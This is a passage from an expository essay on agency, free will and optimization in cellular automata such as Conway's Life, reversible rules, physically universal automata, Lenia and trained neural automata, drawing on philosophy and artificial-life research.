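Gustafsson replaces it with a weaker one: if you can do something that would make *A* true, you can do something that would make *B* true. This holds in the example, because pushing the block makes both true. In the whole argument, the weaker version implies that if the machine could have left the block in place, it could have done something that would have made the past or the laws different. According to Gustafsson's other premises, no one can do this.

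In Life, the same starting board and the same rule always give the same result, so a compatibilist who says the machine could have acted differently has to give up one of them. To see what happens when the block stays, we can change the starting board, or stop the run and put the block back, which breaks the rule once. Taylor and Dennett's approach amounts to accepting that if the machine had acted differently, something earlier would have been slightly different too. This conflicts with Gustafsson's premise that the distant past would have been the same, though it doesn't give the machine the power to change its own past. According to Tufts University's *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, Taylor and Dennett wrote a rebuttal, but the journal *Analysis* wouldn't consider it because there was no reasonable way to make it anonymous.

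### Where did the action originate?

Some incompatibilists care most about where actions originate. Taylor and Dennett quote Robert Kane, who describes free will as the power to be the ultimate creators of our own ends, and says we want it because we want ultimate responsibility. The dodging machine has no such power. Its designer placed the outpost and decided what the warning would trigger, so the designer seems to deserve the credit. If the designer also lives in a deterministic world, we can trace the credit back further.

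Taylor and Dennett reply that incompatibilists confuse causes that are sufficient for an event with causes that are necessary for it. When the leading glider hits the outpost, the states of about 46 million cells are sufficient to determine whether a particular cell will be live 3,400 steps later. Changing most of them would not affect whether the block escapes, but removing a reflector would, so the cause that made the difference is inside the machine.

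This shows that the machine helped to cause the escape, but not that it was the ultimate source. Dennett doesn't think anyone needs to be the ultimate source of what they do. He told Reason magazine that we are partly responsible for our values, and that we take on more of that responsibility as we mature.

He also compares the Consequence Argument to a faulty proof that there are no mammals, which Gustafsson (2023) sets out. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there can have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. The proof fails because mammals evolved gradually. Gustafsson disputes the comparison, and the two arguments look different because the Consequence Argument goes straight from the distant past to the present, without a long series of small steps.

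Indeterminism wouldn't obviously provide ultimate responsibility either. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Taylor and Dennett's view that it adds no worthwhile possibilities or abilities. If a random flip saved the block, the machine would deserve less credit.

### Do real patterns avoid anything?

Most patterns in Life are bad at avoiding danger. A glider, for instance, doesn't steer away from it. In *The Game of Life*, Bostrom (2011) suggests asking which features of Life's rule make its structures more fragile than those in our universe.

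Eaters do better and avoid lasting damage, but an eater deals with a glider only after the glider has hit it. Dennett also quotes an enthusiast's description of a reflector that doesn't avoid the collision either. The incoming glider hits a boat, and the resulting reaction travels round and restores the boat.

The dodging machine is hypothetical, but its parts are familiar, so building it looks feasible. It would protect only one block from one glider, on a lane its designer had chosen, and only if another glider came first. It would also soon break up in a soup.

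Even if it worked, it would be what the AI theorist Gary Drescher calls a situation-action machine, which follows fixed rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Dennett is more interested in Drescher's choice machines, which predict the result of each option and choose the one they value most. A Life computer could run such a program, but to protect itself it would also need sensors that gave it enough warning.

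Dennett's first premise requires only that some deterministic world contains something that avoids harm. The dodging machine would be enough, and arguably so would a character in a world simulated on a Life computer. The lack of a working example is therefore not the main weakness of his argument. Steward's objection would apply just as well to a finished machine, or to a person dodging a baseball in a deterministic universe.

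## What changes when the rule can be run backwards?

Life's rule gives every board exactly one future but often several possible pasts. In a reversible automaton, every board also has exactly one predecessor, so we can run the rule backwards. This makes it much harder to bring about a chosen outcome, because different starting boards can never end up the same.

### Measuring optimization in bits

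In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of outcomes and asks what share of them is at least as good as the one that occurred. If that share is *s*, the optimization amounts to

log₂(1/*s*) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so *s* is 1/4 and the result counts as 2 bits of optimization. Dovetail also measures optimization in bits but reserves the word "power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics.

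The score depends on how likely each outcome would have been without an optimizer. Suppose a machine in Life empties a ten-by-ten patch. If all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are equally likely, this scores 100 bits. But ash has only one object per 153 cells, so the patch would often have been empty anyway, and clearing it scores only a bit or two.

A high score doesn't prove there was an optimizer. Yudkowsky notes that if a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to say that it wants to come up heads. Similarly, a soup that settles into ash scores very highly if we rank settled boards above active ones and count all boards equally, even though the rule alone makes it settle.

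Yudkowsky links his measure to entropy, which is roughly the number of bits we would need to specify a system's exact state. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved, and we don't know its position. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of its entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. We care about the switch and not the photon, so the world has improved by our ranking even though its total entropy hasn't fallen.

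### Squeezing many states into few

In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C describes optimization as bringing many possible starting states to a few final ones, much like Flint's large basin and small target. For example, building materials can start out scattered in many different ways but still end up as the same house.

A world with only two cells, *A* and *B*, shows when this is possible. Each cell is 0 or 1, and the aim is to get *A* to 0. Here is one step under three different rules, with *A* written first:

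| Start | Erase *A* | Swap *A* and *B* | Add *B* to *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 00 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 01 | 11 | 01 |

Under "add", *A* becomes 0 if the two cells match and 1 if they differ. The erasing rule is many-to-one. It turns four states into two and always leaves *A* at 0, even though this world contains no optimizer.

Swapping and adding are one-to-one, so they never reduce the number of possible states. They can still set *A* to 0 if we know something about *B*. If *B* starts at 0, the possible starting states are 00 and 10, which swapping turns into 00 and 01. *A* is now certainly 0, but *B* holds *A*'s old bit. If the two cells start out equal, the possible starting states are 00 and 11, which adding turns into 00 and 01. *A* is again 0, and *B* hasn't changed, because it already held a copy of *A*.

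These cases match the three ways Daniel C lists for an agent to reduce a system's entropy under reversible physics. The agent can push the entropy into the environment, absorb it into its own memory, or use information it already shares with the system. Swapping does the first if *B* belongs to the environment and the second if *B* is the agent's memory, while adding does the third.

Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas particles by opening and closing a small door, fills its memory as it sorts. A particle now on the right may have started there or come through the door. The gas looks the same either way, so in a reversible world the difference has to be stored somewhere else, here in the demon's memory. The demon can continue only while it has free memory, though it can free some if its records are regular enough to compress. *Generalized heat engine* compares this kind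 of process to a refrigerator, which moves uncertainty around without reducing it.

### Flint's question under a reversible rule

The same counting gives a definite answer to Flint's control question for any reversible rule with two states per cell, provided that the board's edges don't break reversibility. Flint's corner has 10⁴⁰ cells. Once we have chosen its pattern, there are 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) ways to fill the rest of the board, and they all lead to different final boards. Suppose the picture requires *k* particular cells to be dead. Only 2^(10⁶⁰ − *k*) boards meet this condition, so the share of random boards on which the corner succeeds is at most

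2^(10⁶⁰ − *k*) / 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) = 2^(10⁴⁰ − *k*).

For this to be at least 1%, *k* can't be more than 10⁴⁰ + 6. A machine can therefore guarantee about as many dead cells as its corner had cells, and no more. If the lines of the smiley face cover 1% of the board, they contain 10⁵⁸ cells, so the answer is no by either of Flint's standards. Allowing a tenth of those cells to be live would reduce the order required by only about half.

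Life isn't subject to this limit. A fresh soup takes one bit per cell to describe, and ash takes perhaps a tenth as much, so the rule removes most of the disorder before any machine has to act. In the discussion of Flint's essay, one commenter guessed that an argument like the one about Maxwell's demon would limit how much ash a machine could clear. Another replied that Life isn't reversible, so entropy can fall across the whole board, which makes a cleaner more plausible. The reply removes one reason to think that clearing ash is impossible, but it doesn't show that a cleaner exists.

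### Altair's proposal

Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* begins with several ways Life differs from our universe. Life has no obvious conservation laws, objects often vanish, and most collisions destroy both objects. Altair thinks these oddities are related to Life's irreversibility, and that a reversible rule would remove most of them. Since the laws of our universe appear reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation, he expects reversible automata to give more relevant conclusions about optimization and agency.

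Reversibility also makes some things easy to prove. For example, every finite reversible board eventually returns to its starting state. The board has finitely many possible states, so one must eventually repeat. The first to repeat must be the starting state. Each state has only one predecessor, so whenever a later state repeats, the state before it has already repeated.

Altair uses this to show that when two spaceships collide on an otherwise empty board, some live cells must eventually leave the area. If all the debris stayed within a fixed region, the region would act as a finite board and its history would be a loop. But if we run the collision backwards, the spaceships fly apart forever, so their history can't be a loop. In Life, by contrast, two gliders can collide and leave nothing.

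In the comments, Altair concludes that if a reversible world has finitely many states, "no long-term optimization is possible", because the world visits every state it can reach equally often. Any improvement under a given ranking of states is undone by the time the world returns to its starting state. Someone replies that an optimizer presumably chooses among possible starting states, which determines the states the world can reach.

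The swapping rule shows that each of them is partly right. Under that rule, 00 and 11 never change, while 01 and 10 turn into each other. Starting the world at 00 keeps *A* at 0 forever, but starting it at 01 gives *A* = 0 only half the time. The choice of loop therefore matters, but only someone outside the world can make it, because whatever an embedded agent does is already part of its loop.

On a large board, the return to the start may not matter much. A board of Flint's size has 2^(10⁶⁰) states, so it could take far longer than his deadline of 10⁶⁰ steps to return to its start. An agent could have lasting success by any ordinary standard well before then, but the limit on how many cells it could clear would still apply.

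### How to build a reversible rule

The usual method divides the board into two-by-two blocks and updates each block separately. At the next step, the division shifts by one cell horizontally and vertically, so that influence can spread between blocks. Norman Margolus, a physicist at MIT, used this arrangement for the billiard-ball automaton. A block has 16 possible states, and the rule is reversible if no two of them turn into the same state.

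| Rule | What happens at each step | What it conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Billiard-ball automaton | A single live cell in a block moves to the opposite corner, and two live cells on one diagonal move to the other. Other blocks don't change. | The number of live cells |
| Single Rotation | A block with exactly one live cell turns by 90 degrees. Other blocks don't change. | The number of live cells |
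| Critters | A block with two live cells doesn't change. In every other block, all four cells flip, and a block that had three live cells also turns by 180 degrees. | The number of live cells, compared every second step |
| Second-order rules | The automaton applies an ordinary rule to the present board and subtracts the previous board. | Depends on the ordinary rule |

In the billiard-ball automaton, a lone live cell travels diagonally in a straight line. *Physics-like Models of Computation* (Margolus, 1984) uses pairs of such cells as balls. When balls collide, they deflect each other, so the path of one shows whether the other was present. Collisions can therefore act as logic gates, and with mirrors to direct the balls, they can be combined into a universal computer.

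The mirrors are made of squares of four live cells, placed so that each square always lies across two blocks:

```
first division      second division
. # | # .           . | # # | .
. # | # .           --+-----+--
                    . | # # | .
```

Each half of the square is a pair of neighbouring live cells, and the rule never changes a block that contains such a pair. So the square lasts forever, whatever hits it. It has the same shape as Life's block, which most nearby disturbances destroy or displace.

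Under the Single Rotation rule, a lone live cell circles back to where it started in four steps. Larger groups can travel, and *Single Rotation Spaceships (205 of them)* (2014), by the enthusiast who named the rule, collects 205 that do.

Tommaso Toffoli and Margolus described Critters in 1987. It behaves similarly to Life, but an empty board becomes completely live at the next step and empty again at the step after that. Because the number of live cells can't grow over time, a replicator in Critters would need a supply of them as raw material.

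Second-order rules, which Margolus credits to Edward Fredkin, can turn any rule *f* into a reversible one. The next state of a cell is

*c*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*c*(*t*)) − *c*(*t* − 1),

where *f* also looks at neighbouring cells and the subtraction wraps around, so that 0 − 1 = 1 if there are two states. Two successive boards determine the next one. They also determine the previous one, because we can rearrange the formula to get *c*(*t* − 1) = *f*(*c*(*t*)) − *c*(*t* + 1).

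Under the reversible rule, a cell is live at the next step when the state Life's rule would give it differs from its state one step before the current one. Suppose one board is empty and the next has a single live cell. In Life that cell would die and not return. Under the reversible rule it disappears for one step, returns at the next, and keeps alternating forever. A block present on two successive boards vanishes on the third, returns for the next two, and repeats this cycle.

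This version of Life is reversible but doesn't conserve live cells. Margolus points out that a rule can also conserve live cells without being reversible. Getting one of Altair's two wishes therefore doesn't guarantee the other. Some second-order rules have a quantity that resembles energy. In one of Margolus's examples, the number of moving signals falls during a collision while the number of another kind of pattern rises, and the total stays the same.

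### Life without ash or eaters

A random board under a reversible rule doesn't settle. Margolus reports that it looks just as random at every step. This is expected because most boards look random and very few look simple, so a one-to-one rule can turn only a few random-looking boards into simple ones. He compares a random start to a gas at maximum entropy, in which little happens. More interesting histories come from small patterns on an empty background.

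Eaters are impossible too. An eater alone on a board is a still life, so it is its own predecessor. Under a reversible rule it can have no other predecessor, so a board with a glider on it can never turn into a board with only the eater. Margolus gives a similar reason why two colliding signals can't stop. If we ran the automaton backwards, nothing would determine when they start moving again.

The missing information is often still on the board, but would be hard to use. Margolus compares this to having two copies of a document. A reversible process with access to both could turn them into one copy and some blank paper, but two separate processes that each act on one copy couldn't. Similarly, a reversible automaton spreads information out as correlations between distant cells. Creatures inside it couldn't use most of these correlations, so for them entropy would increase.

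### Physical universality

A universal computer may have no power over its surroundings. Scott Aaronson's blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* imagines a universe of "ivory-tower, eggheaded nerds" who can work on famous mathematical problems but can't build a shelter against a hail of live cells. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, proposed a stronger property. An automaton is physically universal if, for every finite region *X* and every function *f* that turns patterns on *X* into patterns on *X*, there are a pattern *φ* for the cells outside *X* and a number of steps *t* such that

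starting from *φ* outside and *x* inside, *X* contains *f*(*x*) after *t* steps, for every *x*.

For example, *f* might turn every live cell in a 1,000-by-1,000 square dead and every dead cell live. The same *φ* has to work whatever the square contains, so the machinery outside must in effect detect its contents. Being able to set a region to any chosen pattern isn't enough. Janzing notes that a rule that only shifts the whole board sideways can do that, because we can put the pattern next to the region and wait.

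Life isn't physically universal, because it has twins, patterns with the same successor. Whatever surrounds them, twins can't later become two different patterns. Reversibility alone doesn't make an automaton physically universal. The billiard-ball automaton is reversible, but it allows impenetrable walls, and no machine outside a walled box could detect or change what was inside.

In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Schaeffer (2014) answered Janzing's question by constructing the first known example. As Aaronson explains, it consists of particles that move diagonally and change course only when three of them meet in a two-by-two square. If the rest of the board is empty, any finite group of particles soon separates into four clouds that fly off in the four diagonal directions. To transform a region, machinery outside it catches the clouds, computes what the region contained,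 calculates the desired result and sends in new clouds that converge to form it. The construction runs in Golly, a program for simulating cellular automata, but a tiny amount of noise would ruin it.

Salo and Törmä built a one-dimensional version in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015). *A Physically Universal Turing Machine* (2020) extends the idea to Turing machines.

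### Control from outside makes it hard to last

Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton, no finite machine can keep a region in a fixed state forever in all possible surroundings. Suppose a machine could do this from step *t*₀ onwards. Because the automaton is physically universal, some arrangement of the surrounding cells would swap the contents of the machine and its region with those of an area more than *t*₀ cells away. The swap would take more than *t*₀ steps, because information moves at most one cell per step. The region would then contain whatever had been in the distant area, so the machine would have failed.

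In *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, Janzing and Wocjan (2017) asked what resources it takes to keep a process going, such as switching one cell on and off indefinitely. A blinker in Life does this until something hits it. A wall of indestructible cells would protect the blinker, and the billiard-ball automaton can protect a similar device with mirrors. Schaeffer's automaton has no such walls. One way to switch a cell there is to send a beam of alternating particles and gaps through it, but each extra switch requires a longer beam. Janzing and Wocjan proved that no design avoids this growth. Even returning a region to its original state after *t* steps, whatever that state was, requires an apparatus at least *t* cells wide. They left open whether every physically universal automaton has this requirement.

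Physical universality is therefore very different from the control Flint asks about, in which a small corner steers a large random region. In Janzing's definition, the controller surrounds its target and may be as large as necessary, and its designer can set every cell outside the target. By the counting argument used for Flint's board, emptying a region of *n* cells, whatever it contains, requires at least *n* prepared cells to absorb the disorder. An agent in a physically universal world would also be vulnerable, since for any machine there are surroundings that would turn it into something else.

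### Somewhere to put the disorder

An agent needs a supply of order to start with if it is to put its surroundings in order under a reversible rule. Janzing suggests a starting board with one half random and the other half empty, like a hot region next to a cold one. Interesting structures could then start growing at the border. If half of Flint's board started empty, the counting argument would allow a machine to guarantee about 5 × 10⁵⁹ dead cells, more than enough for the face, instead of 10⁴⁰. Thinning out the soup evenly wouldn't help under a rule that conserves live cells, because a random arrangement is already as disordered as that number of live cells allows.

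*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that also starts with an imbalance. Each cell holds a whole number of units of energy and passes some of them to neighbours that have less, so the total never changes. From a noisy disk of concentrated energy, coherent structures emerged that could do work, although the automaton had no goals and did no learning. The paper calls these structures "intelligence-like", but they wouldn't meet Flint's criterion unless a small change could make them produce a different chosen shape. The rule conserves energy, but that doesn't guarantee that it can be run backwards.

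## Do continuous and trained automata support sturdier agents?

A cell in Life is either live or dead, with no state in between, and one extra live neighbour is often enough to switch it. This is part of the reason a few stray cells can destroy a glider. Artificial life researchers have tried to get sturdier patterns by smoothing the rule and by using machine learning to find rules that support them.

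### How Lenia works

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, described a family of automata in which a cell's state can be any number from 0 to 1. To update a cell, we first take a weighted average *u* of the states in a disc around it. The weights, called the kernel, usually form a smooth ring, so cells about halfway to the edge count most. A growth function then turns *u* into a number between −1 and 1:

*G*(*u*) = 2 exp(−(*u* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1.

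Growth is highest when *u* equals *μ*, and *σ* determines how far *u* can stray before growth turns negative. Finally, we add a small fraction of the growth to the cell's state:

new state = old state + Δ*t* × *G*(*u*),

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

The best-known creature in Lenia is Orbium, a disc that glides across the board. Chan's version uses *μ* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.016, so a cell grows only if *u* is between about 0.131 and 0.169. If Δ*t* is 0.1, a cell in state 1 with nothing around it takes ten steps to fade to 0.

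Life is a special case of this scheme in which each of a cell's eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of 1/2, for a total of 8.5. Growth is +1 if *u* is between 0.28 and 0.42 (a weighted sum between 2.38 and 3.57) and −1 otherwise. The only cells within this range are dead cells with three live neighbours, which have a sum of 3, and live cells with two or three, which have a sum of 2.5 or 3.5. With a time step of 1, each cell goes straight to 0 or 1.

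Lenia's creatures cope better with small disturbances, perhaps because a single cell has less effect on *u* relative to the width of the growth range. In Life, one neighbour changes *u* by about 0.12, and the growth range is only 0.14 wide. In Lenia, a neighbourhood with a radius of 13 cells, which Chan used in some experiments, contains about 530 cells. One of them can change *u* by at most about 0.005, while Orbium's growth range is 0.038 wide. The small time step also helps, because a cell that briefly has the wrong average changes only slightly and can change back.

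This comparison favors Lenia, since one cell is a much smaller part of an Orbium than of a glider. But an Orbium can recover from larger changes too. Chan shrank one from a kernel radius of 185 cells to 15 and then enlarged it again. This left it blocky, but it eventually regained its smooth shape. Averaging doesn't explain how a creature restores its overall form, and Chan writes that the mechanisms of self-regulation are "not well understood".

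Two Orbium that collide may bounce off each other, merge, or continue side by side, but sometimes one or both still disappear, or the collision sets off growth that never stops. Each species also exists only within a limited range of *μ* and *σ*. Orbium hardly changes when the grid becomes finer, but some other creatures do. The 2024 paper *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* concerns gliders whose survival depends on how the simulation divides up space and time.

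### Conserving matter in Flow-Lenia

In Lenia, the total amount of matter can change, so a creature can vanish or spread without limit. *Flow-Lenia* (2022) introduced a version that keeps the total constant. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) developed it further in a longer paper of the same name.

Flow-Lenia calculates growth in the same way as Lenia but treats it as a measure of how attractive each place is. Matter flows toward more attractive places unless it is too crowded. With one kind of matter, the flow at each cell is

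*F* = (1 − *α*)∇*U* − *α*∇*A*.

Here ∇*U* points in the direction in which attractiveness rises fastest, and ∇*A* does the same for the density of matter. The weight *α* is the square of the ratio of the cell's density to a critical density, capped at 1. At half the critical density, *α* is 1/4, so attraction has three times the weight of spreading out. At the critical density, matter only spreads out. The rule then moves each cell's matter along the flow and divides it among the cells where it lands. The shares add up to 1, so no matter appears or disappears.

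Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 randomly chosen sets of rule parameters in Lenia and Flow-Lenia for 150 steps. Most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, while most left an empty board or an exploding pattern in Lenia. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to search for rules and starting patterns that produce fast movement in one direction. It found good ones in Flow-Lenia but only exploding patterns in Lenia.

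Conserving mass doesn't guarantee that a creature survives, because its scattered fragments have the same total mass as the intact creature. In their discussion of obstacles, Plantec and colleagues acknowledge that their creatures can't disappear when disturbed, which makes it hard to compare their survival with that of Lenia's creatures.

Flow-Lenia also allows creatures with different rules to share a board. Each bit of matter can carry its own rule parameters, which set how much each kernel counts. When matter from several places arrives in the same cell, the rule selects one set of parameters at random, with the highest probability for the source that sent the most matter. All the matter in the cell then follows those parameters, so a creature can grow by converting its neighbours' matter.

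In runs of 500,000 steps with occasional random mutations, some sets of parameters took over while others died out, and a few formed stable structures together. The number of different sets rose more slowly than the mutation rate, which Plantec and colleagues see as a sign of competition. But they count any difference in parameters as a new species, even if it doesn't change how the creature behaves.

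### Training creatures to get past obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, 2025) looked for Lenia creatures that could be called agents. They require a "sensorimotor agent" to form its own body, keep itself together and behave usefully in its surroundings. In practice, it must be a compact moving pattern that survives at least 95% of runs on a board with obstacles.

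The obstacles are discs that destroy any matter entering them and have no effect at a distance. A creature can detect an obstacle only when contact deforms its body. It has no central controller, so any change of direction has to come from how its body regrows.

The search adjusts 130 parameters of the rule together with the starting pattern, a 40-by-40 square. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little beyond those that earlier patterns have reached.
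2. Take the stored rule and starting pattern that came closest to it, often with some random changes.
3. Run Lenia for 50 steps with randomly placed obstacles, and measure how far the result differs from a small disc of matter at the target. Use gradient descent, which works out how a slight change to each parameter would affect this error, to improve the rule and the pattern. Repeat this step many times.
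4. Test the result with 20 new arrangements of obstacles and store it.

Gradient descent works here because Lenia's rule is smooth. The variety of targets also matters, because the patterns that reached the furthest position often came from patterns that had first reached somewhere else. Early targets are in open space, and later ones are among the obstacles.

Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave stable moving creatures, and 261 of those passed the obstacle test, which lasts 2,000 steps, forty times as long as a training run. Random search tried 117,000 combinations and found 30 moving creatures, 20 of which passed. Both methods used about the same number of simulations, so the fair comparison is 261 successes with 20. The search's results varied a lot between runs, with two runs producing 183 of the 261 successes and one producing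 none, according to the preprint (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024).

The preprint also gives survival rates in conditions that were not part of the training. These are averages for the ten best creatures from each source, including ones that Chan had found largely by hand:

| Test | Trained | Random search | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
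| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Very noisy starting pattern | 94% | 79% | 32% |
| Strong noise during the run | 32% | 44% | 70% |
| Stronger noise during the run | 3% | 18% | 56% |

The first row is weak evidence that training helps, because a creature had to pass a similar test to get into the table. The results for moving obstacles are better evidence. When Hamon and colleagues repeated the search without obstacles, they got faster creatures that were much worse at surviving moving obstacles, even compared with equally fast creatures trained with obstacles.

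Training made creatures sturdier against collisions but not against noise, which the creatures found by hand survive best. This may be because the trained creatures move nearly six times as fast among obstacles, which could leave them less time to correct errors as they rebuild themselves, but the tests don't settle this. In another test, each cell updated only about a fifth of the time. Nearly all the creatures survived, including those found by hand, so this kind of sturdiness seems to come from Lenia itself.

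Hamon and colleagues also erased part of a creature by hand. It regrew the missing part and turned in a new direction, much as it does after hitting an obstacle. Several creatures placed on one board often stayed separate even though training had involved only one at a time. Sometimes a collision produced a third creature, which could also get past obstacles.

These survival rates aren't comparable with the glider's 1 in 786, which is for a single step in random surroundings. Hamon and colleagues relate their test to Beer's cognitive domain, but they could only sample disturbances. Their creatures come closer than a glider to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity, because when damaged they tend to move away from the cause, though they respond only after contact. Hamon and colleagues suggest that future environments could require some form of memory, so that creatures would have to anticipate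 disturbances.

### Growing an image from one cell

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) describes automata trained to grow a chosen image, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers, some of which give its colour and opacity. Fixed filters measure how each number changes horizontally and vertically across the neighbouring cells, which gives 32 more numbers. A small neural network, the same for every cell, takes all 48 and outputs a change to each of the cell's 16 numbers. Each cell has a 50% chance of updating at each step, so the rule has to work without all cells changing together.

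To train the network, Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the automaton from the single cell, compared the result with the target image, and used gradient descent to reduce the difference. They did this in three versions:

| Version | Added to the training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | Nothing | The image forms, but afterwards it may explode, decay or happen to stay stable |
| Persistent | A pool of earlier results, which serve as starting points for later runs | The image lasts and often regrows some damaged parts |
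| Regenerating | The same pool, with part of some images erased before a run | The image regrows parts that someone erases |

The growing version fails because each training run stops once the image has formed, so nothing penalizes a rule for what happens next. The pool fixes this by starting some runs from finished or nearly finished images, which the rule has to preserve. Erasing part of an image adds damaged versions to the starting points. In Flint's terms, this enlarges the basin of attraction around the target.

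On the web page, readers can click to erase part of the image and watch it grow back. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* notes that even some of the growing models can regenerate parts, although they weren't trained to. But unlike Hamon and colleagues' creatures, none of these versions has to deal with an unfamiliar obstacle that stays in place.

### Optimizing the rule or the pattern

A regenerating lizard does not answer Flint's control question, even though one cell determines what a much larger region looks like, because that cell contains almost no information about the lizard. The information is in the roughly 8,000 weights of the network that every cell follows. Changing the image means retraining the network, which amounts to changing the laws of physics across the whole board.

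In Flint's question, the rule is fixed and a designer can choose only the pattern in the corner. Nobody chose Life's rule to make the surrounding cells help form a smiley face, so the instructions for drawing one must be in the corner. The portrait of Conway described earlier is closer to Flint's question in this respect, because the program adjusted only the starting board.

The distinction also matters for retargetability. A small change to a pattern could make a machine in Life draw a different picture, while changing the picture in a neural automaton usually means changing the rule.

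Hamon and colleagues optimized both the rule and the starting pattern, but tests with noisy starting patterns suggest that their creatures depend mostly on the rule. With the rule fixed, even a heavily altered starting square usually grew into a working creature. A simple uneven disc could also grow into the same shape, and a large disc split into several creatures, although many smaller discs died.

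Flow-Lenia with travelling parameters could bring the two closer together. Its underlying rule stays fixed, and a creature's parameters are part of the state of its cells. One could therefore choose the matter and parameters in a small corner, fill the rest of the board at random, and measure how much of the final board the corner determines. The corner pattern might be able to take over matter, by converting it, that a machine in Life would have to clear away. But it would also have to arrange that matter into a chosen picture, and Plantec and colleagues studied only which species spread, not whether a species could do this.

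Researchers could also apply Flint's question to a trained rule by freezing the rule before they choose the target. They would search only for a starting pattern and test it against random surroundings not used in the search. A success would be evidence about what patterns can do under that rule, but not about how many other rules allow the same thing.

### Are these systems good testbeds?

In the discussion of *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, a commenter argued that continuous automata may suit research on agency better than Life does, because they seem to support sturdier and more complex behaviour, and gradient descent makes that behaviour easier to find. The commenter suggested optimizing a whole board for a measure of individuality, such as Krakauer and colleagues', to see whether anything we would recognize as an individual appeared. This could reveal that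 a measure gives a high score to something that is plainly not an individual, which applying it to a known creature can't do.

Another advantage is that researchers can vary and measure recovery. For example, they can compare creatures from searches with and without obstacles, or speed up the obstacles until the creatures fail.

The main objection is that training builds in much of what the researchers then observe. Hamon and colleagues' error measure favors patterns that reach a distant place as a compact body, so the search predictably finds compact bodies that travel. The bodies' survival among fast obstacles and their tendency to stay separate are more informative, because the search never tested for either. But Hamon and colleagues suspect that the bodies stay separate because training penalized excessive growth.

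Searching for a rule that produces agents causes a related problem. Finding one shows that such rules exist, but not that agents are likely under a rule nobody chose for that purpose. Random search gives some idea of how rare they are in this part of Lenia, with about one success per 5,850 attempts. Life is different because Conway wasn't looking for agents when he chose its rule.

Results are harder to prove as well. Beer's exhaustive test of a glider's surroundings wouldn't be possible in Lenia, because even with only ten possible states per cell, a neighbourhood of 530 cells would have 10⁵³⁰ arrangements. The mathematical version of Lenia, with truly continuous space and time, also takes some care to define. *Existence of Life in Lenia* (2022) assumes that the growth function is bounded and never changes too steeply, which excludes the sudden jumps that turn Lenia into Life. Gaul's attempt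 to extend Beer's theory to continuous space met similar difficulties.

Automated searches also need some way to decide what counts as lifelike. Chan selected many of the first 400 or so species by eye, partly for their novelty and beauty, and found that automatic exploration worked poorly without a program that could recognize patterns. *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (2024) uses algorithms that collect many different good results instead of a single best one. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) has a person guide the search, and its test systems include a version of Lenia with 41 parameters. Human guidance can help a search find patterns that a fixed score would miss, but it makes it harder to tell how often lifelike patterns arise without someone looking for them.

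Tests of agency also require a choice between a specific standard and a general one. Hamon and colleagues propose their tests as a baseline for comparing self-organizing creatures, but acknowledge that the tests are specific to their system. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) aims for a more general standard, using information measures of how far a system and its environment each determine the system's behaviour. It tries these measures in a small experiment in Life, which has discrete states.
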